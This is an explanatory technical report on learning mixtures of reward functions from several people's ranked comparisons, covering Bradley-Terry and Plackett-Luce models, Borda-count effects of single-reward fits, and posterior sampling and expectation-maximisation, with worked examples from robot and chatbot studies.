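# Active preference-based learning of multimodal reward functions from multiple experts

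## Learning a reward from several people's comparisons

Active preference-based learning of multimodal reward functions is a group of machine-learning methods for learning what several people want from an automated system, such as a robot or a language model, when their preferences differ. The system shows people examples of its behaviour and asks which they prefer. It uses their answers to estimate a set of reward functions, which score each behaviour, and the share of answers that belongs to each function. "Active" means that the system chooses each question based on earlier answers. An "expert" is anyone who answers, with or without special skill.

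In this report, a multimodal reward is a set of distinct reward functions together with their shares. The term extends the statistical meaning of "mode", a peak of a distribution. Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" usually describes systems that take in several kinds of data, such as images and sound. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses both senses, describing demonstrations and comparisons as different "data modalities" and also discussing multimodal rewards. A mode may correspond to a person, a group, a task or a mood.

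### Scoring a behaviour

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one behaviour. Raw sequences are hard to compare, so a designer chooses a list of features, numbers that capture what a person might care about, and writes Φ(ξ) for the features of trajectory ξ. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, put a banana on a shelf. They recorded 351 trajectories, one for every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three grip points on the banana and 13 positions on the shelf. Of the 13 features that describe each trajectory, three mark the shelf, one records whether the robot avoided knocking anything off, and nine describe speed, grip and position.

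The simplest reward function is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ)

Here ω is the list of weights. Someone who wants the banana on the top shelf and hates accidents has large weights on the top-shelf feature and on the feature for dropping nothing. Learning what this person wants means estimating ω. A linear reward can still express nonlinear preferences if the designer adds suitable features. For example, the banana task includes both speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and speed × (1 − speed). That product is largest at medium speed, so a positive weight on it can express a preference for medium speed. But no choice of weights can express a concern that the features leave out.

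In principle the designer could also write down the weights, but Bıyık notes that this is very hard to get right for complex tasks, and much of robotics has turned to demonstrations instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations, assuming that the person performs the task nearly as well as possible. People seldom do when steering a robot arm with many joints, because the controls are awkward and people can keep track of only so much at once. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues add in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people struggle even to give a trajectory a numerical rating.

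Saying which of two trajectories is better is easier than demonstrating one, but it provides less information. A demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way, whereas a comparison shows only which whole trajectory a person prefers. Because people's time is limited, a method that relies on comparisons should choose them well.

### From an answer to a belief

People are not perfectly consistent, and a method needs some model of how their answers relate to their rewards. For a choice between two trajectories A and B, the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

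P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so only the difference in reward matters. The log-odds of choosing A equal R(A) − R(B). The person picks A 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, about 73% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is higher by 3.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result of this formula, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether a person likes any of the options. With a linear reward, the difference in reward between A and B is ω·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), so any feature with the same value in both drops out. Comparing two trajectories that differ only in speed therefore provides information only about speed.

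One answer rarely determines the weights, so a common Bayesian approach is to keep a probability distribution over all candidate values of ω and update it after each answer. The distribution before any answers is called the prior. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after them, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed answers under each candidate. Suppose there are only two equally likely candidates at the start, a weight of +1 on speed (the person likes it fast) and a weight of −1 (the person likes it slow). The system shows two trajectories that are identical except that A is one unit faster. If the person picks A, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the posterior probability that the person likes speed rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The same answer to a second such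 question raises it to 0.88. Actual methods apply the same principle to a continuous range of weights, where the posterior has to be approximated.

A query is the set of trajectories that the system shows. In active querying, the learner chooses its inputs and observes the responses, rather than passively receiving data (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*). *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that knows only that the right speed for reaching towards a plate is between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a correct answer would rule out half the candidates. But nobody can tell the two speeds apart, so the robot would learn almost nothing from the answer. A good query is one whose answer the system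 cannot predict and the person can give with confidence. Choosing the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, favours such queries.

### Three shelves, more than one right answer

Everything so far assumes that all the answers come from a single ω, but that assumption can easily fail, as in the banana task. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. One user might rank the shelves top, bottom, middle, while another, who wants fruit kept with fruit, ranks them middle, top, bottom. Neither is mistaken; Myers and colleagues told their study participants that there was no one correct choice. If the robot pools these answers to learn one reward, it has to fit that reward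 to contradictory rankings.

Learning a separate reward for each person avoids mixing different people's answers, but it spreads the data thin. Thirty answers from ten people come to three answers each, for a task with thirteen weights. If six of the ten want the top shelf, the system has to learn the same preference six times. A person can also have more than one mode. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry, and Bıyık describes how people stuck behind a slow car grow impatient and temporarily put more weight on efficiency relative to avoiding collisions. Separating answers by person would still mix the answers such a driver gives in different moods.

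Labelling every answer with its mode would avoid this problem. In the banana example, the answers could be labelled by favourite shelf, but in driving data it is unclear what should count as timid or aggressive. The labeller would also need to know the modes beforehand, and discovering them is a large part of the purpose of learning the rewards. So the data are usually a mixture, with no record of which reward produced which answer.

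A more flexible reward function does not solve the problem either. Bıyık discusses a left turn across traffic in which a truck hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver can accelerate and clear the junction in time, while a timid one creeps forward and brakes sharply when the other car appears. Both avoid an accident, but a driver who does something in between may not. A nonlinear reward can score both styles above the dangerous behavior in between, but it is still one function, so it must rank one of them above the other for everyone. A multimodal reward can represent both people who rank the outcomes aggressive, timid, accident and people who rank them timid, aggressive, accident.

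### Origins

The method builds most directly on active learning of a single robot reward. Sadigh and colleagues built a system that generates pairs of driving trajectories consistent with the car's dynamics and asks a person to compare the pair whose answer should eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward weights. In simulated driving, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not generate them, and the researchers also tested it with people. Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues chose queries by information gain instead of volume, and users reported that the questions were easier to answer, both in simulated tasks and with a real Fetch robot. Both studies assume the person has one fixed reward.

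Much of the earlier research on multiple experts assumed that they all shared one goal and differed only in reliability, so it treated any disagreement as somebody's error. Some work on demonstrations, however, had already allowed for several reward functions behind one set of data. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a driver who wants to get safely to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. If the trips were labelled by intention, the problem would split into separate, ordinary ones, but unlabelled trips are much easier to collect. Their algorithm starts from random guesses at the reward functions. It then alternates between computing the probability that each demonstration came from each reward function and refitting every reward function to the demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities.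 Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, followed with a Bayesian version that uses a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that does not require the number of groups in advance. Both methods still depend on demonstrations, which bring their own difficulties in robotics.

In recommendation research, *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2012) models each user's preferences as a weighted sum of a few functions that all users share. The model can therefore use other people's answers to help learn the preferences of someone who has answered only a few questions, which largely addresses the problem of having little data per person. The system actively chooses which pairs to ask about, and the researchers evaluated it on data that included film preferences, tastes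 in sushi and votes in the 2010 British general election. However, it needs to know who gave each answer, and it learns only one preference function per user, so a driver who prefers different things in different moods would still be modelled with a single compromise.

Myers and colleagues combine these ideas in a method where people judge trajectories instead of demonstrating them, the answers come from an unknown mixture of rewards, and the system chooses the queries. They ask people to rank several trajectories because comparing pairs is not always enough to tell the modes apart.

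### The working parts

The method starts with a model of how people answer. It assumes M reward functions, or modes, each with a share α, and the shares add up to 1. For each answer, a mode is drawn at random with probability equal to its share, and the person ranks the trajectories by that mode's reward, with some noise. The noise follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. For the banana, M might be 2, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The designer has to supply M, and the system learns the shares.

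The method estimates the rewards and shares from the rankings. Myers and colleagues start with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for the weights and treat every way of dividing up the shares as equally likely. Each ranking updates a joint posterior over the weights and shares. The system doesn't have to identify which mode a ranking came from, because the calculation adds up the ranking's probability under each mode, weighted by that mode's share.

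The system uses that posterior to choose the next query. Finding the best full sequence of queries is computationally intractable even with one reward and pairwise comparisons, so the system looks only one query ahead and picks the set of trajectories with the highest expected information gain. The person ranks them, the system updates the posterior, and the process repeats until it reaches the query limit.

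The system now holds several reward functions, but a robot can follow only one at a time. Myers and colleagues train a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, on each learned reward. They do this in a simulated lunar lander because such training on a real Fetch robot would be infeasible and unsafe. The shares do not determine which policy to run for which person. A share of 0.6 is an estimate that a preference lay behind 60% of the answers, and a particular user may well hold a different preference.

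## What a single reward learns when people disagree

Suppose a robot can carry out three trajectories, L, M and R, which differ in one feature, such as how far to the right the robot passes a table. The feature's values are −1 for L, 0 for M and +1 for R. One expert, who supplies 60% of the answers, gives the feature a weight of +2 and so ranks R first, M second and L last. The other expert, who supplies the remaining 40%, gives it a weight of −2 and ranks the trajectories in the reverse order.

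### One weight for two experts

Write σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that a person chooses an item whose reward is higher by x. The features of R and L differ by 2, so R is worth 4 more than L to the +2 expert and 4 less to the −2 expert. Across all the answers, R beats L with probability

0.6 × σ(4) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.596

R and M differ by only 1, so R beats M with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 ≈ 0.576. M beats L equally often.

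Now fit a single weight w to a very large number of answers, spread equally over the three pairs. The best w is the one that makes the observed answers most probable. At that point the prediction errors, each multiplied by the pair's difference in the feature, cancel out:

2 × (0.576 − σ(w)) + 2 × (0.596 − σ(2w)) = 0

The first 2 comes from the two pairs that differ by 1, and the second from R and L differing by 2. The solution is w ≈ 0.233, since σ(0.233) + σ(0.466) = 0.558 + 0.614 = 1.172 = 0.576 + 0.596.

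| Comparison | +2 expert | −2 expert | All answers | Single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R over M | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| M over L | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| R over L | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.614 |

The fitted weight describes someone who barely cares about the feature, although both experts care a lot. It also differs from their average weight, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. R ranks first under any positive weight, however small, so a robot that maximises this reward chooses R every time, which is the worst outcome for the −2 expert.

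The fit also gets every pair slightly wrong, and a more flexible reward would not help. Reward differences add up, so under any single reward the log-odds of R over L must equal those of R over M plus those of M over L. In the mixed answers, R over M and M over L each have log-odds of 0.31, which would give R over L log-odds of 0.61, but the actual value is 0.39. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when answers come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no choice of reward function can remove. The paper's lower bound on this error grows as the groups' choice probabilities move apart.

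The compromise depends on which questions the system asks. The fitted weight would be 0.307 if it asked only about neighbouring trajectories and 0.195 if it asked only about R and L. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), when choices are close to 50-50, a single fit is approximately a weighted least-squares compromise between the pairs' log-odds, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. Here that approximation gives 0.2325, very close to the exact answer. This is awkward for active learning, which asks about some pairs more than others by design. Uneven questions affect only how fast the system learns when there is one true reward, but they also affect what it learns when there are two.

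More answers don't fix the problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves, for a Bradley-Terry model with non-negative weights, that the posterior concentrates on the closest-fitting weights even if the model is wrong. In the example, after 3,000 answers the posterior would be centered on 0.233 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Both experts' true weights would be more than 60 standard deviations away, but a system that measured its progress by its own uncertainty would appear nearly finished.

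### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model fit to mixed answers ranks items by their Borda counts. An item's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other items. R's Borda count is (0.576 + 0.596) / 2 ≈ 0.586, M's is 0.5 and L's is 0.414. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function flexible enough to give each item any score.

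Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof based on the fact that, at the best fit, slightly raising or lowering one item's score cannot improve the likelihood. This means the item's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the item's score, so items with higher Borda counts must have higher scores. In the table, the fit's predictions for R against M and R against L are both wrong, but they average 0.586, exactly as the answers do.

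The order by Borda count can differ from the order by average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of majority rule with two chatbot responses. All users give response 1 a reward of 0.5. For response 2, 90% of users give a reward of 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. The average reward is therefore 0.5 for response 1 and −0.1 for response 2. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model response 2 wins 56% of the comparisons between them, because each comparison counts as at most one win, however strongly the user feels. The Borda counts, which here include each response's comparison with itself as half a win, are 0.47 for response 1 and 0.53 for response 2, so a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the offensive response higher.

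In another of their examples, an irrelevant alternative changes the order. Half the users give response 1 a reward of 6 and response 2 a reward of 1, and the other half give them 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins head-to-head. Then a response 3 is added that everyone values at 2. Response 1 usually beats it in both halves and wins 86% of the time overall. Response 2 usually loses to it in one half and wins only 63% overall. The Borda counts become 0.62 for response 1 and 0.55 for response 2, so response 1 now ranks higher, although no user has changed their reward for either.

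These cases are constructed, but the sensitivity also appears in survey data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They then varied how often each option would come up in comparisons. This could change the Borda order in 306 of the questions, about 20%, and the top option in 136.

Whether any of this is a failure depends on what the single reward should do. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, which some designers may want. The usual complaint is that it favours bland options. In a third example from Shirali and colleagues, there are three groups of equal size. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Medium comes first by Borda count and last by average reward. But a small group with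 extreme preferences can dominate the average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the order by average reward from anonymous comparisons. In the offensive-response example, the system receives only the result that response 2 wins 56% of the time, which would also be the result if every user mildly preferred response 2.

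### When the reward is linear

Robot rewards are usually linear in a fixed list of features, and even the Borda result can fail for such rewards. As Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, when three items lie on a line, as L, M and R do, a linear reward can rank them in only two of the six possible orders. If M had the highest Borda count because many people wanted the robot to keep to the middle, no weight on this one feature could rank M first.

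Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear fit can also rank two items in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers. Their counterexample has two features and two groups, with weights in the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The groups disagree about most pairs, and with suitable group sizes the fitted weights point close to (1, 0). A small change that lowers the first feature by one unit and raises the second by two is worth −1 + 2 = +1 to the first group and +1 to the second, so everyone wants it, but it is worth about −1 under the fitted weights.

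Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why this happens. When people disagree about a pair, predicting a large difference in reward raises the loss sharply, because it gives one side's answers a very low probability. Disagreement therefore in effect limits the size of the weights, which is also why w shrank to 0.233 in the L-M-R example. Within that limit, the fit favours the comparisons that are most common or have the largest feature differences, so it can misrank a pair with a small feature difference even when everyone agrees on it. They show that the failure persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. For linear rewards, they restore agreement with unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the feature differences are equal in length and spread evenly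 over all directions, which an active learner's comparisons will seldom satisfy.

### Learning the spread of rewards

One response to disagreement is to keep a single model but have it report how much people disagree about each item. This is distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduce in the same paper. It learns a distribution of rewards for each item, in place of one number. In one variant the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

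P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution for either item pulls the probability towards 0.5. Another variant replaces the bell curve with probabilities on a fixed grid of reward values, which can represent two separate peaks.

The test used items numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an item's reward equalled its number. From 0.8 up, a factor hidden from the model made the reward either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. An ordinary model with a single reward per item closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models gave wide distributions above 0.8, where the hidden factor affected the reward.

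The method also yields r², the fraction of the variation in reward that the visible features explain. On a set of chatbot comparisons where raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, r² was 0.89 and 0.77 for bell-curve models trained on each half separately, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower value indicated the mixture without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. The learned spread can also be used to score responses more cautiously. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward trained on both halves scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its learned distribution, in the grid variant, cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

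But the method does not learn which values belong to which expert. Even if it learned the L-M-R distributions exactly, R would be worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and L the reverse. The model draws the two values independently, so L and R would be worth the same in 48% of draws (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), although neither expert values them equally. The model misses the link between liking R and disliking L, which a robot would need to work out a person's other preferences from one answer. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) found this problem in a simulated maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places. A single reward averaged the goals, the distributional model showed high variance but did not recover either user's reward, and policies trained on these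 rewards performed poorly. They found a similar weakness with language models.

### One reward against two

Myers and colleagues compared learning one reward with learning two. They simulated 100 pairs of experts, drawing the weights and shares at random from their prior, and had each pair answer 15 queries, ranking six trajectories each time. They chose the queries at random to avoid favouring either model. With two rewards, the error in the learned weights fell as the experts answered more queries. With one, the median error stayed roughly constant and the mean rose, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

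The measure accounts for part of this gap. It adds up the squared distances from the learned weights to each expert's true weights, and the single-reward model has only one set of learned weights to compare with both experts. Its sum therefore cannot be less than half the squared distance between the two experts' weights. In the L-M-R example the minimum is 8, at w = 0, and the fitted weight of 0.233 gives about 8.1. The single reward's poor result was therefore predictable, and the more informative finding is that 15 rankings were enough for the two-reward model to make progress.

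Predicting people's answers is a fairer test, because a single reward could in principle do well at it. Myers and colleagues used the random queries from their user studies, learning from 15 rankings and predicting 10 others. They scored each method by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the ranking people chose, so values closer to zero are better. In the LunarLander simulation, the single-reward baseline scored −8.23 and the two-reward model −5.91, a highly significant difference. On the Fetch robot, the scores were −5.21 and −4.70, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

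On LunarLander, the single-reward baseline did worse than guessing. Six items have 720 possible rankings, and giving each the same probability scores a log-probability of −6.58. The baseline scored lower because it was not a fitted Plackett-Luce model. It added up the features of the top-ranked trajectory in each query and rescaled the total to length 1, which ignores the other five trajectories and their order. The fixed length also prevents the weights from shrinking towards zero when answers conflict, as they would in a proper fit. The two-reward model did beat guessing, giving the actual rankings about twice the probability in geometric average, but we can't tell from this comparison how much worse a well-fitted single reward would have done.

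A simulation with five true modes gives better evidence, because the single reward was fitted with the same procedure as the alternatives. The paper's own method was run with M set to 1, 3, 5 and 7, and only M = 1, the single reward, predicted rankings significantly worse. The experts were still simulated, however.

### When one reward is enough

If everyone has the same reward and differs only in noise, one reward is the correct model. One reward can also be good enough when people's rewards differ but their preferences are weak compared with the noise in their choices. If the experts' weights in the L-M-R example shrink from ±2 to ±0.2, R beats L 52.0% of the time and M 51.0%, and the fitted weight is 0.0396, almost exactly the average of 0.04. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight around 50%, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging rewards.

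*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper bound on the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the item with the highest Borda count. The bound depends on β, which measures how strongly differences in utility drive people's choices. The bound is about 1.17 at β = 1 and 4.3 at β = 4, and it approaches 1 as β goes to zero.

Strong disagreement can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fit orders items by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent between items and identically distributed, under a mild condition on that distribution. Idiosyncratic tastes might come close to meeting these conditions. Two camps that want opposite things do not, because someone who likes R more than average will reliably like L less than average. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They fail in the L-M-R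 example, but the single fit still gives the right order by average reward (R, M, L).

Sometimes a system must follow one policy for everyone because it cannot tell its users apart, or because, as Shirali and colleagues note, a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Even then, fitting a single reward is not necessarily the best way to choose that policy. They suggest learning a reward for each type of user and then averaging them, which in their example would reject the offensive response. This is hard because the offended users would choose that response only about once in 36,000 direct comparisons. A few of their answers would show which response they prefer, but it would take a great many to show how strongly.

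## Modelling and fitting several rewards

To learn a reward for each type of user, a system must calculate the probability of an answer without knowing which type of user gave it. The standard formula covers rankings of any length, the shortest of which is a pairwise comparison.

### Drawing a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe this as drawing balls one at a time from a bag that holds one ball for each item, where better items have balls of higher value. The probability of drawing a particular ball is its value divided by the total value of the balls still in the bag, and the order of drawing is the ranking. In reward learning, the value of a trajectory is the exponential of its reward.

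With several rewards, one step comes first: draw a mode m with probability α_m, then use that mode's reward for the whole ranking. If ξ₁ is the best trajectory and ξ_K the worst, the ranking's probability is

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K) = Σ_m α_m × Π_{i=1…K} [ exp(ω_m·Φ(ξ_i)) / Σ_{j=i…K} exp(ω_m·Φ(ξ_j)) ]

The product runs over the positions in the ranking from first to last, and each denominator includes only the trajectories not yet placed. The outer sum is over the modes because any of them could have produced the ranking. Myers and colleagues fit this mixture.

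In the L-M-R example, the +2 expert gives R a reward of 2, M 0 and L −2, so the balls have values of 7.39, 1 and 0.135. This expert draws R first with probability 7.39 / 8.52 = 0.867, then M before L with probability 1 / 1.135 = 0.881. The ranking R, M, L therefore has probability 0.867 × 0.881 = 0.763. The −2 expert gives this ranking a probability of 0.002, so its probability under the mixture is 0.6 × 0.763 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.459. The last column below uses the single weight of 0.233 fitted to pairwise answers.

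| Ranking | +2 expert | −2 expert | Mixture | Single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, M, L | 0.763 | 0.002 | 0.459 | 0.231 |
| R, L, M | 0.103 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.183 |
| M, R, L | 0.115 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.201 |
| M, L, R | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.047 | 0.126 |
| L, R, M | 0.014 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| L, M, R | 0.002 | 0.763 | 0.307 | 0.115 |

The single fit was never wrong by more than 0.02 on pairs, but it predicts that M comes first in 33% of rankings, while M comes first in only 12% of the mixture's rankings. The mixture's rankings still match the pairwise answers exactly, since the probabilities of the three rankings that put R above M add up to 0.576, the same as in direct comparisons. Rankings carry extra information because the mode is drawn only once per ranking, so whoever puts R first usually puts L last, and whoever puts L first usually puts R last. Separate anonymous comparisons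 lose that link because each may come from a different expert.

Refitting the single weight to rankings barely helps. The weight rises to about 0.262, but the predicted chance that M comes first stays at 33%. A weight of +2 or −2 would give the correct 12%, but R would then beat L 98% or 2% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A reward with a free score for each item could match how often each item comes first, but it would then put M last 69% of the time, compared with 12% in the mixture.

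On (geometric) average, each ranking multiplies the odds in favour of the true mixture over the single fit by 1.46, and each pairwise comparison multiplies them by 1.0007. Ten rankings therefore provide as much evidence as more than 5,000 comparisons. However, ruling out a single reward is easier than recovering the two correct ones, and short rankings are not always enough to recover them.

### Sampling the posterior

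Myers and colleagues give every weight of every mode an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the shares a uniform prior. After n rankings x₁, …, x_n, Bayes' rule gives

posterior(ω, α) ∝ prior(ω, α) × Π_{t=1…n} P(x_t | ω, α)

The right-hand side is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights and shares, but turning it into a probability requires dividing by its total over all settings. For the banana task with two modes, that total is an integral over 27 dimensions (26 weights and one free share) with no simple formula. Expanding the product doesn't help much, since there are 32,768 ways to divide 15 rankings between two modes.

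The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids the integral by drawing samples. It starts a chain at some setting and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the right-hand side is higher at the new setting, the chain moves there. If it is lower, say 0.3 times as high, the chain moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. The unknown total cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

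However, a Markov chain may need many steps to represent the posterior well. Consecutive states are nearly the same, so a thousand of them may contain little more information than a few independent samples. A chain that has reached one peak of the posterior may also take a long time to cross the region of low probability between it and another peak. The conventional approach is to run one long chain, discard the early states and keep a state at regular intervals. Myers and colleagues instead run 100 chains of 200 steps in parallel and keep only the last state of each. No two samples then come from the same chain, and different chains can finish on different peaks.

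The researchers demonstrate the benefit of many short chains on an example with two modes, equal shares and a single feature. The data are two contradictory answers to a comparison between trajectories with feature values of 50 and −50. A positive and a negative weight together explain both answers, whereas two weights of the same sign explain only one. The posterior therefore has one peak where ω₁ is positive and ω₂ is negative, and another where the signs are reversed. A chain can move between the peaks only by changing both signs at almost the same time. The researchers ran a single chain for 2,000 steps, discarded the first 200 and kept every 18th state after that. They also ran 100 chains of 20 steps each. Both approaches used 2,000 steps to produce 100 samples, but the samples from the short chains were spread far more evenly over the two peaks.

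If short chains stop before they converge, the number that finish on each peak depends on where they started as well as on how much probability the peak holds.

### Swapped labels

The two peaks in that demonstration describe the same multimodal reward. In both, one mode favours high values of the feature and the other favours low values, and only the numbering of the modes differs. This is called label switching. Renumbering the modes does not change the likelihood, so every solution with M distinct modes appears in M! copies, which is 2 for two modes and 120 for five. The single chain's failure was therefore harmless here, since either peak alone describes the whole reward. It would matter if the peaks described different rewards, as they can after a few answers, when the rankings could plausibly be divided among the modes in several ways.

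Covering all the copies creates a different problem, because averaging the samples mixes up the experts. In the L-M-R example, a perfect sampler would return weights of (+2, −2) with shares of (0.6, 0.4) half the time, and (−2, +2) with (0.4, 0.6) the other half. The average has two weights of 0 and two shares of 0.5, which describes neither expert. Predictions of people's answers are unaffected, because the likelihood is a sum over the modes, so their order doesn't matter. But Myers and colleagues suggest either the posterior mean or the maximum-likelihood setting as the final estimate, and only the maximum-likelihood setting is safe without first matching up the labels.

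One remedy is to number the modes from largest share to smallest. This works poorly when two shares are nearly equal, because their order changes from sample to sample. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) instead applies relabelling algorithms, which rearrange the samples after the run so that each number refers to the same mode in every sample. It also recommends starting the chain at the most probable setting, which a faster algorithm can find beforehand.

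### Expectation-maximisation

That faster algorithm is expectation-maximisation, which looks for one best setting instead of a set of samples. It alternates between the same two steps that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used for demonstrations. The E-step uses the current weights and shares to compute the probability that ranking x_t came from mode m:

q_{t,m} = α_m P_m(x_t) / Σ_k α_k P_k(x_t)

Here P_m is the Plackett-Luce probability under mode m alone. The M-step sets each mode's share to the average of that mode's q values. It then refits each mode's weights to all the rankings, weighting ranking x_t by q_{t,m}.

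Suppose the algorithm has a very large number of rankings of L, M and R, and starts with weights of +1 and −1 and equal shares. The ranking R, M, L has probability 0.486 under the first mode and 0.024 under the second, so the E-step gives a 95% probability that it came from the first. For R, L, M, that probability is 73%. After one M-step, the weights are 1.72 and −1.36 and the shares are 0.58 and 0.42, closer to the true values of 2, −2, 0.6 and 0.4.

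The algorithm can fail from poor starting weights. If both weights begin at the same value, the E-step divides every ranking in the same proportions and the M-step gives both modes the same new weight, 0.262, so the modes stay identical. Starting the two weights at different values can still lead to a poor local peak, so users usually run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the best result.

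Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, identify these restarts and the M-step as two major sources of computation. When every item has its own score, the M-step becomes slow as the number of items grows. Some earlier algorithms speed it up by maximising a simpler function, but the result may differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Their own algorithm starts from a better initial estimate. It records each ranking as a list of zeros and ones, with one digit for each pair of items, and groups similar lists into as many clusters as there are modes. Within each cluster, it converts the pairwise win rates into log-odds and finds the scores that fit them best. For the M-step, it builds a random walk that moves from losing items to winning ones, and recovers the scores from how often the walk visits each item. This maximises the true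 likelihood and works with 100 or more items.

In their main setting, everyone ranks every item. A robot's users, by contrast, rank perhaps six trajectories out of hundreds, so most pairs never appear in the same ranking. Linear rewards partly offset this, because the M-step has to fit only 13 weights per mode in the banana task, however many trajectories there are, and each refit has no local peaks to get stuck on. The greater drawback for active learning is that expectation-maximisation returns a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. A system that chooses queries by information gain needs that measure, which is a good reason to use sampling despite the extra computation.

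### Matching frequencies

The method of moments compares how often certain events happen in the data with how often the model predicts them. In the L-M-R example, suppose the experts' weights are w and −w. Either expert puts M first with probability 1 / (1 + e^w + e^−w), so the observed frequency of 0.117 gives w = 2. R comes first with probability 0.867α + 0.016(1 − α), and the observed 0.526 gives α = 0.6. These two frequencies determine both unknowns without a starting guess.

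Zhao and colleagues use 20 frequencies for two modes and four items. Four measure how often each item comes first, twelve measure how often each ordered pair of items takes the top two places, and four measure how often particular complete rankings occur. An optimiser then finds the parameters whose predicted frequencies are closest to the observed ones. The researchers prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters as the number of rankings grows, provided no item's value is too close to zero.

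The method's advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass through the data to count the events, whereas expectation-maximisation goes through all the rankings in every round. In simulations with up to 2,000 rankings, it was much faster than an expectation-maximisation algorithm, and more accurate once there were more than 1,000. But the researchers stopped the other algorithm after 10 or 20 rounds to keep the running times comparable, without checking whether it had converged. The result therefore supports using the method of moments when computing time is short, but doesn't show that expectation-maximisation would be less accurate if run to convergence.

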